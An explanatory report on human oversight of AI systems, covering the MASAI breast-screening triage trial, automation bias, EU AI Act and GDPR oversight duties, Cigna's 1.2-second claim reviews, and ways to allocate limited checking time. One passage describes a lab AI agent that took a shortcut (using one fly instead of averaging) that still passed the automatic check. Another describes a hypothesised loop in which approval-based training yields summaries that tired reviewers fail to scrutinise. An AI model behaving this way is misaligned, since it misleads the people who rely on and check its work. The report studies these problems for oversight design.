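Lång and colleagues counted the cancers at each risk score among the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

| Risk score | Readers | Mammograms | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, except the riskiest 1% | Two | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| Riskiest 1% | Two | 490 | 136 | 4 |

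The mammograms that scored 10 made up 7% of the total and contained 85% of the cancers found. Some cancers with low scores probably went unnoticed because fewer people looked for them. But earlier studies of the same software, on images that radiologists had read without it, gave similar figures of 87% to 90%.

A radiologist reading the high-risk list encountered a cancer in about one mammogram in 14, compared with one in 200 under double reading. The researchers wanted this difference because they expected the prevalence effect to make readers miss fewer cancers on the high-risk list and raise fewer false alarms on the low-risk one.

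This arrangement is much less demanding for people than approving every verdict of an AI system, as users of coding agents do with commands. At least one radiologist reads every image. The software decides how many do, and the radiologists decide whether the woman needs more tests. They also overruled the software often. They recalled only 39% of the women it placed in the riskiest 1%, although their instructions were to recall all but the obvious false alarms.

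The hospital also finds out later about many of its mistakes. Sweden's regional cancer registries record a missed cancer once doctors diagnose it, whether or not anyone suspected an error at screening. Without the count of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, nobody could have told whether using fewer readings had led to more missed cancers. Courts have no comparable record of the invented citations that nobody noticed.

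### Cancers that might never have caused harm

Detecting more cancers is not always better, because screening can find a cancer that would never have troubled the woman in her lifetime. This is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to surgery and other treatment she did not need.

Two large, randomly assigned groups should develop about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the comparison group at screening or in the next two years. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 unexplained. Chance could account for some of these. Others may be slow-growing cancers that women in the comparison group also have but that won't be found until a later screening, and the rest would be overdiagnosis.

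Screening sensitivity in the trial (the share of known cancers that screening found) was 80.5% (76.4–84.2) with AI and 73.8% (68.9–78.3) without. These figures can't settle the question, because overdiagnosed cancers count as cancers found.

In situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue, are the usual concern, and the AI group had 68 of them, compared with 45 in the other group. But for the main type of in situ cancer, each group had three low-grade cases, which are the most likely to be harmless. More than half of the AI group's extra cases of that type were high-grade.

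AI-supported reading found 16 invasive cancers of an aggressive type called triple-negative, compared with 6 found without AI. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, so this only partly eases the concern about overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, interprets the extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Later screening rounds will test that view, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the extra ones were caught early, but hardly fewer if they were harmless.

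### Other countries and other software

One centre read all of MASAI's images, and the trial used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine. Sweden also recalls few women by international standards. Studies elsewhere have found similar results but had weaker designs.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a different product, Mia, on 10,889 women in Scotland who all had ordinary double reading. The software recommended recalling 1,345 women whom the radiologists had cleared. Radiologists looked again at those images, usually for 30 seconds or less, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 more cancers. One cancer for every 122 extra reviews is a good yield from images that people had already cleared.

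De Vries and colleagues also simulated using the software as the second reader when it agreed with the first that a woman needed no recall. Together with the extra reviews, this would have found 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer readings, or 19% fewer if three people take part in each extra review. A simulation can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew that nobody would read the mammogram after them.

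The Danish Capital Region has used AI in its routine screening programme since November 2021. One radiologist reads the mammograms that the software rates low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest. About two thirds of mammograms were low-risk, so the number of readings by radiologists fell by a third. The share of screened women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%. Women screened in the AI period had generally waited longer since their previous mammogram, which gives cancers more time to grow, but detection also rose among women with similar waits. Data on interval cancers were not yet available in February 2026.

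A threshold that works in one hospital may not work in another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run of Google's software at 12 British sites, where researchers had to recalibrate the software because the data differed from the earlier test data. Even in MASAI, 7.2% of mammograms scored 10, instead of the intended 10%. A programme that missed such a shift could leave risky images with only one reader. A weekly count of mammograms at each score is a mechanical check that would reveal the shift.

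Better evidence from outside Sweden may come from Britain, where a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing software as the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### When the score is wrong

A low AI score on a mammogram that shows cancer removes the second reader and also gives the first reader reason to expect no cancer. Experiments suggest that the effect on the first reader can be large.

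In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They gave the radiologists suggestions supposedly from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

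AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment on false reassurance. When the software failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

These experiments used far more wrong suggestions than would occur in a screening programme, and no patient depended on the answers. MASAI took place in real screening, so its results already include any automation bias its radiologists had. They still found more cancers, with no sign of more interval cancers. But the trial enrolled women for only 20 months, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the software once they believe it is safe.

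Newer software may not solve the problem either. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a 2026 study of Norwegian mammograms, compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score, 10, to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% with the older version. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening.

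### Experience and practice

Of MASAI's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read mammograms alone. The experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that less experienced readers would be more likely to accept a wrong AI score. Other programmes can copy MASAI's rule, but this may be difficult for those that adopt AI because they are short of experienced radiologists.

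Radiologists might also lose skill as they read less. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read 2,800 if her workload fell by 44%, and software would influence how she read each of them. MASAI could not test this because random assignment meant its radiologists still read without AI about half the time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, counts breast screening among the uses with the strongest evidence of benefit, but that evidence concerns results with the software in use.

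A programme could keep its radiologists in practice by continuing to double-read a random tenth of mammograms without AI. By the figures above, it would need about 12,470 readings per 10,000 women, still 40% fewer than if it double-read every mammogram. The double-read tenth would also give it a permanent comparison group for checking whether the software or the readers were getting worse.

### Images that nobody reads

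Some researchers would go further and let software clear the lowest-risk images alone. A study of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, compared double reading with a system in which software passed low-risk mammograms as normal and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

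If a recall takes as much time as 30 to 50 readings, as Vejborg estimates, the extra recalls would use up between a sixth and just over a quarter of the time saved. The rise in recalls came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a form of X-ray that shows the breast in layers, both recalls and detection stayed about the same.

If the software alone had cleared every mammogram that scored 1 to 7 in MASAI, human readings would have fallen from 11,550 to about 3,900 per 10,000 women. The programme would have missed six of the 244 cancers (2.5%) found among the first 40,000 women. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a similar result from a Norwegian study of past tomosynthesis images, where cutting human readings by about 70% would have meant missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

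Some of those six women may have reported a lump. About a quarter of recalls among MASAI's single-read women were for symptoms, and a system that clears images automatically would still have to send such women to a doctor.

In the Danish programme, a radiologist still reads the low-risk images. Over 13 months, radiologists read 53,438 of these images and found 14 cancers, all of which were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists could compare the images with earlier ones, which the software couldn't do. In a simulation on older Danish images, radiologists produced 2,107 false positives, while AI alone produced 5,825 when it was set to match their sensitivity. Using AI alone only for low-risk women, and to recall the highest-risk women directly, produced a quarter fewer false positives than the radiologists did, with a sensitivity of 69.7% compared with their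 70.8%.

At 50 readings an hour, radiologists spent about 1,070 hours finding those 14 cancers, or 76 hours per cancer. By Vejborg's estimate, they could do between 1,070 and 1,780 examinations of recalled women in the same time. If women with symptoms are waiting for such examinations, the radiologists might find more cancers by examining them instead. But a programme that stops reading low-risk images would no longer find those 14 cancers at screening, and would need to follow interval cancers closely to learn how many it was missing.

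Radiologists could also use some of the time that triage saves to read MRI scans of women whose mammograms look clear but whose risk is high. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI, AI selected such women for an additional MRI scan. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan.

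## Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers usually require human oversight of AI without requiring a test like the Swedish breast-screening trial, which tried out a division of work on more than 100,000 women and counted the cancers that appeared afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications, assess credit or help the police.

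### Duties under the EU AI Act

The Act divides the duties between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

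Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias. It requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. A provider could argue that a warning in the manual meets this requirement, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instruction does not reliably remove the bias.

A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd to a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the system's operator, according to an explanatory passage of the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces.

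A second person helps more when the two people make their errors independently. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 30% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second person accepts whatever the first has confirmed, the figure stays at 30%. The Act requires separate checks but does not explicitly require the deployer to hide the first answer from the second person. EU or national law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

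The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But deployers may organise their own resources, so they largely decide how many cases each reviewer gets. "Support" could include enough time for review, though the article does not mention this.

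A provider could limit the deployer's freedom through its instructions. If they specified at least four minutes for each case as an oversight measure, the deployer would have to comply. Few providers will want to do this, because it would make their product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to an updated copy of *Article 26*.

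### Automated decisions and token reviewers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The rule has exceptions, including explicit consent, but someone who consented can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

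Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The rule does not apply if a person makes the decision, so organisations have a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. In guidelines from 2018, European data-protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

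Courts have also considered how much human reviewers actually influence decisions, whatever their formal role. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the drivers' cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. That December, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even though the lender formally makes the final decision.

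The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published the TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* in 2025. The paper calls it a mistake to assume that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises the system. It defines oversight as meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions. This standard is harder to meet than one that only requires a person to be present, but the Supervisor does not offer it as an interpretation of the law.

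### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer can reject it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation, based partly on internal records, into how Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, conducted these reviews.

Cigna kept a list, called PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. Software set aside claims that did not match the list. According to former employees, company doctors then rejected these claims in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000,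 which would take about 40 hours at that speed.

One of the rejected claims was for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. He appealed, but a second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who read his file found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

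Comparing the codes on a claim with a list is a mechanical check, but deciding whether a patient needed a test requires judgement. Van Terheyden's doctor had ordered the test because of persistent bone pain, and Cigna's doctors could not have learned that without opening his file.

The capacity condition shows how far Cigna was from reviewing these claims properly. For comparison, Cigna's internal dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for a prior authorization, a request to approve expensive care in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by the doctors' group PNHP. Debby Day, a doctor who worked there, recalled colleagues telling her that four minutes was too short to do a good job. The table assumes that a doctor works 320 hours in two months.

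| Time per claim | Hours for 300,000 claims | Full-time doctors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 | 0.3 |
| 30 seconds | 2,500 | 8 |
| 4 minutes | 20,000 | 63 |

Many PxDx claims were presumably simpler than prior authorizations, so they may have needed less than four minutes each. But no doctor can open and read a file in 1.2 seconds. A regulator with these figures could conclude that the doctors were not reviewing individual files, without having to judge how hard any of them tried.

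Cigna had a financial reason to keep reviews short. An ordinary rejection, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had often found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, less than an ordinary review would have cost. Four minutes of a doctor's time, at an assumed $150 an hour, would have cost $10. Cigna might therefore still have saved money with a brief review of each rejection, if software had put the relevant records in front of the doctor.

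### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna called the investigation "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the right codes. In a fuller statement quoted by Hilton (2025) in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Cigna said that the review happens only after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra even when it rejects a claim. It also said that the process is standard in the industry and "not powered by AI or an algorithm".

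A doctor who approves the results of a list of codes in bulk has the same problem as one who approves the output of a language model, even though the list is much simpler than most modern AI. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

Patients had filed that lawsuit in July 2023 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, because PxDx let them approve or deny each claim. Judge Dale Drozd did not accept this argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. He wrote that Cigna's reading conflicted with the plain language of the plan, because it would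 let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

California law also allows only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional to reject care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that, by the patients' account, Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each request, which was too little time even to oversee the algorithm.

At this stage the judge had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true, so he did not find that Cigna had broken the law. Courthouse News reports that he dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients also lost their claims about PxDx because Cigna submitted evidence that it did not use PxDx on their bills and they offered no evidence in response.

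By August 2026 two patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to both sides' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court has scheduled a trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. On 30 October the California patients asked the judge to let the case cover 3 million Cigna members (Hoff, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, 2026).

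### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Courts can expose reviews done in name only, but the policy researcher Ben Green argues that even sincere reviews often fail. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or to be "meaningfully" involved.

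Green argues that these policies assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes. He reviewed the research and concluded that people generally can't do this reliably. They accept bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the decision worse. A rule that depends on people to catch mistakes therefore leaves most of the algorithm's faults in place.

He also argues that such rules can do harm. A government agency may find it hard to defend letting an unreliable algorithm decide alone who gets a benefit. But if an official signs each decision, the agency can present the algorithm's output as mere advice, and the public may feel safe when it isn't. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official, who becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

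Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and present evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas under most current rules somebody has to show afterwards that the oversight failed.

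The MASAI trial shows that such evidence can be gathered, though it can take a lot of work. A small town that wants software to sort housing applications can't run a trial with 100,000 people, but it could test its staff on a few hundred old applications with known errors. Test results can go out of date. Uber's second operator might have done well in a test in early 2017, but Uber removed that job within the year. An agency would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the software or the workload.

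Green wrote about governments, and his second stage is hard to apply to private companies because the public does not vote on how an insurer handles claims. The first stage would be easier to apply. An insurance regulator could have asked Cigna for evidence that its doctors' reviews corrected errors in the list, before allowing the company to count them as reviews.

### Responsibility without the means

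In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a Data & Society report, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that companies treat users as the safety mechanism for AI agents without giving them the authority or resources to supervise those agents. In their framework, an overseer must know what the system can do, see what it is doing, control its behavior and have a chance to intervene in time. They found that developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

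Passi and Singh illustrate the problem with Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two of the American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a user would need half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

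They also observed a biology laboratory that was testing AI agents on routine analysis. One agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved when a light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly instead. That fly happened to be typical, so the result fell within the range that the automatic check accepted. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

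In another task, an agent had to classify a walking fly's leg movements. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks, so he could see at a glance if the analysis had gone badly wrong. The plot could not reveal every error, since it would still look right if the agent shifted every label by one video frame. But it was more useful than a complete log because it let him quickly use his knowledge of flies.

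*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". It applies Bainbridge's warning about lost skills to AI agents and adds a risk specific to AI systems that learn from users' approval. A tired reviewer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of quality, training will produce more such summaries, making it even harder for the reviewer to notice problems.

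They describe this loop as a possibility and do not demonstrate it in a deployed system. Their evidence that AI use weakens people's judgement includes self-reports from programmers and early results on brain activity during essay writing, which are weak support for such a broad claim. Passi is an author of both publications, so the two are not fully independent. The claim that overseers lack time and usable information has much better support, including the experiments on approval prompts. Mitchell and colleagues also exaggerate when they call the tools that users need "virtually absent", since some coding agents already offer sandboxes and plans that users can review.

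They criticize governance rules for listing what an overseer must be able to do, such as interpret the output and intervene, with little about whether a person can realistically do it at every decision. Article 14 fits this description fairly well. It requires that a person be able to override the system, which is technically possible even with 1.2 seconds per case.

### Reasons to keep a person in charge

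Catching errors is only one reason to have a human decision-maker, so someone could accept all this evidence and still want the law to require one. A person who has lost a benefit or a job also needs somebody who can listen to an explanation and change the decision. Van Terheyden got his money back because a doctor outside the company read his file and had the power to overrule Cigna.

A human decision-maker can also be held accountable in ways that software can't. Lawyers can question a doctor under oath about how she reviewed a claim, and a licensing board can discipline her. In the California case, lawyers had questioned several Cigna witnesses by August 2026. If the law had let software reject the claims alone, the 1.2 seconds would not have been evidence of anything improper.

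People also know things that the system's designers left out. A list of accepted tests and a model trained on past cases both reflect typical patients, but a doctor may recognise that an unusual combination of symptoms justifies a test that the list excludes. Such cases matter a great deal to the patients concerned, though they may be too rare to affect the system's average accuracy.

These arguments support human review most strongly after someone has objected to a decision. The reviewer then has a specific complaint to examine and good reason to suspect an error, unlike a doctor approving hundreds of claims in a row. Reviewing only appeals also takes less time. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx rejection, or 15,000 of the 300,000. Spending half an hour on each appeal would take 7,500 hours, compared with 20,000 hours to spend four minutes on every rejection.

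An appeal helps only the people who make one. In 2023, private Medicare plans, which cover mostly older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. Patients appealed about 12% of these refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that success rate can't be assumed to apply to the other 2.8 million refusals. But if only one in ten of those was wrong, 280,000 wrong refusals were never appealed.

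The AI Act also addresses part of the criticism. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, so the whole task doesn't fall to the person at the screen. Oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so a provider can't lawfully use a reviewer as an excuse for an inaccurate system. A regulator could also decide that people can't "effectively" oversee a system whose interface lets them reject 50 cases without opening one. It is not known whether regulators will interpret the word so strictly.

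### Evidence of workload and detection

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a maximum workload or a minimum time per case, or requires anyone to measure how many of the system's errors its overseers catch. The GDPR guidelines describe the reviewer's powers and the information she should consider, but not how long she needs. Like the 10th Circuit's rule on citations, these rules require somebody to check without ensuring that she has time to do it.

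Official advice is somewhat more specific, though it does not bind companies as a law does. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that organisations give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time", and it discusses audits and sampling as ways to check the reviewers' work. Britain's data-protection regulator advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers accept or reject the software's output. It warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the output and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, the decisions may legally count as solely automated. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline that goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph.

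Technical standards could define "effectively" in measurable terms. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The standards were behind schedule, which was one reason for postponing the deadlines. The extra time allows the drafters to include a test of how people perform.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. Cigna's process might well have passed a checklist, because its reviewers were qualified doctors with the authority to approve or deny claims, and a doctor signed each rejection. An experiment could have mixed in claims that Cigna should have paid and counted how many the doctors approved. Doctors who never opened a file would have approved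 hardly any of them.

Mitchell and colleagues propose cheaper measurements that an organisation could make all the time. It could track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. It could also plant errors in the reviewers' queue. They warn that an employer could misuse such data to monitor staff, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of doing the job. For example, a reviewer who must spend at least four minutes on each file could leave it open for that long while reading something else.

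If a system's automatic logs record when a case appeared and when the reviewer decided it, the deployer can calculate the time per case from records that Article 26 already requires it to keep. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities, who could ask for the figures. Cigna already had similar figures, because it sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

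## How to divide a limited checking budget

An organisation that measures its reviewers' time will often find that they don't have enough hours to check every output properly. It then has to choose what people check. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Stop the system from producing output that nobody needs.
2. Have software run the mechanical checks on every output that is left.
3. Rank the remaining outputs by the expected loss that each minute of review would avoid, and have people review from the top of the list.
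4. Check a random sample of the outputs that people have not reviewed.
5. Measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

The first step is to produce less output that needs checking, which is easy to forget because it involves no checking. The New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message could have saved reading time by having the software draft fewer replies.

### A worked example

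Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them are bad. If people review all 10,000 and catch 13.6% of the bad ones, as testers did with dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, about 173 bad outputs get through.

Now suppose software checks every output first and catches 80% of the bad ones, which leaves 40. Reviewers then read only the riskiest 500 outputs (5%), which contain 20 of those 40. With time to read properly, they catch 60% of the 20, or 12. The 8 they miss and the 20 in the unread outputs get through, for a total of 28.

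These inputs are illustrative. The comparison also favours the second method by assuming that reviewers catch 60% of errors instead of 13.6%. If they could catch 60% while reading everything, 80 bad outputs would get through. But at six minutes each, reading all 10,000 outputs would take 1,000 hours, compared with 50 hours for 500. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Bad outputs that get through |
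|---|---|
| None | 28 |
| Software catches 95% | 7 |
| Software catches 50% | 70 |
| The riskiest 500 contain 80% of the remaining bad outputs | 21 |
| The riskiest 500 contain only 5% of them, as a random 500 would | 39 |
| Reviewers catch 90% of what they read | 22 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6% of what they read | 37 |
| The office first drops 2,500 needless outputs with the same error rate | 21 |

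The software's catch rate makes the biggest difference because the software checks every output. A rate of 80% is realistic only if most of the errors are mechanical. If half of them need judgement and the software misses all of those, at least 100 bad outputs remain for the reviewers to find.

A good ranking could plausibly place half the errors in the 5% of outputs it ranks highest. In MASAI, for example, the 7% of mammograms that scored highest contained 85% of the cancers found. A poor ranking wastes almost all of the reviewers' time. With a random ranking, they spend 50 hours to catch one bad output.

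So far, the example has not included false alarms. If the software wrongly flags 2% of the 9,800 good outputs, it raises 196 false alarms along with its 160 correct flags. Checking all 356 takes nearly 36 hours, on top of the 50 hours for the riskiest outputs. If it wrongly flags 10% of the good outputs, there are 1,140 flags in total, which take 114 hours to check.

People who check flags also dismiss some of the correct ones. If they dismiss one in ten, 16 more bad outputs get through, which is more than the 12 they caught in the riskiest 500. Where possible, it is therefore better to have the system redo a flagged output, or to drop it, as a doctor can with a drafted message. But if the output is a decision about somebody's benefits, dropping it would harm the applicant, so a person has to check it.

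### Ranking by loss avoided

The value of each minute of checking is the expected loss the check avoids divided by the minutes it takes. The table uses three invented outputs.

| Output | Chance of an error | Chance the check catches it | Loss avoided | Minutes | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | 1% | 50% | £20,000 | 30 | £3.33 |
| Invoice | 2% | 80% | £500 | 4 | £2.00 |
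| Photo caption | 10% | 90% | £20 | 1 | £1.80 |

The contract clause comes first, although it is the least likely to be wrong and takes the longest to check. Ranking by the chance of an error alone would reverse the order. If a reviewer's time costs £30 an hour, or 50p a minute, all three checks are worth making. She should stop when checking the next output on the list is worth less than 50p a minute.

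Rough categories may be enough to decide what people should check first, even though nobody can measure exactly how much harm a missed diagnosis or an unfair refusal does. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) describes a project to correct two collections of English sentences translated into formal logic. An AI judge marked each translation "yes", "no" or "unsure". People first reviewed the translations whose verdicts were unreadable, then those marked "unsure", "no" and "yes", in that order. The translations marked "yes" were the most accurate for every model tested, and accuracy rose fastest while people worked through the first groups.

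In a long task, the best place to check may be near the beginning. Wang and colleagues also recorded where errors entered the 95 failed agent runs they studied. The typical error entered 18% of the way through, and the typical gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a 100-step task, an error at step 18 would become visible at about step 85. The figures are approximate because an AI model located the errors, but they suggest reviewing the plan and the first few decisions before the agent builds on them.

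### Learning when to ask a person

A ranked list works when all the outputs are available at once. If they arrive one at a time, the system has to decide immediately whether to handle each one itself or pass it to a person. Researchers call training an algorithm to make this choice "learning to defer".

A good algorithm for deferring cases to an expert has to estimate the expert's accuracy as well as the system's. Suppose a system has a 60% chance of reading one scan correctly and an 80% chance with another. A radiologist would have a 62% chance with the first and a 98% chance with the second. If she has time for only one, she should read the second, where she adds 18 percentage points instead of 2. The obvious rule, deferring the cases where the system is least sure, would spend her time on the first scan.

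Most of these algorithms learn their rule in advance from past cases with known answers and recorded expert decisions, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). Some also limit how many cases each expert receives. Under such a limit, a case should go to an expert only if her review is more valuable there than on the other cases competing for her time, so the algorithm should defer fewer cases to her as her queue grows.

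*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that keeps learning while experts work through a limited queue of cases it defers to them. Their answers arrive late, and the system gets none for the cases it handles itself, so it could keep mishandling one kind of case without expert correction.

The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also tracks how much work the expert has already done, because her accuracy may change as she handles more cases. It sets an upper and a lower limit on her workload. The lower limit could help experts keep their skills, because the system must leave them some cases.

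### Equal accuracy, unequal review

A simpler method is to defer every answer below a fixed level of confidence. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 AI agents and 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent answered and stated its confidence as a percentage.

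For each agent, the researchers used half of the cases to choose the confidence threshold that needed the least human review. They then tested that threshold on the other half. The threshold passed only if the results made it unlikely that the true accuracy of the agent and its reviewers together was below 76%.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to pass, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6%. Over 10,000 cases, at six minutes per review, that is a difference of 96 hours.

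Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its errors better than GPT-5.4's did. Sonnet 5 was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 60%, and chance would give 50%.

If the agent keeps a share c of the cases and gets a share a of those right, and reviewers get a share h of the rest right, then

overall reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

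Sonnet 5 decided 70.4% of the cases itself and was right on about 84% of them. If human reviewers are right on 90% of the rest (h = 90%), overall reliability is about 86%. GPT-5.4 sent more cases to review but was right on only about 78% of those it kept, so its overall reliability was lower, at 83%. Both figures are above 76% because the researchers had built in a safety margin.

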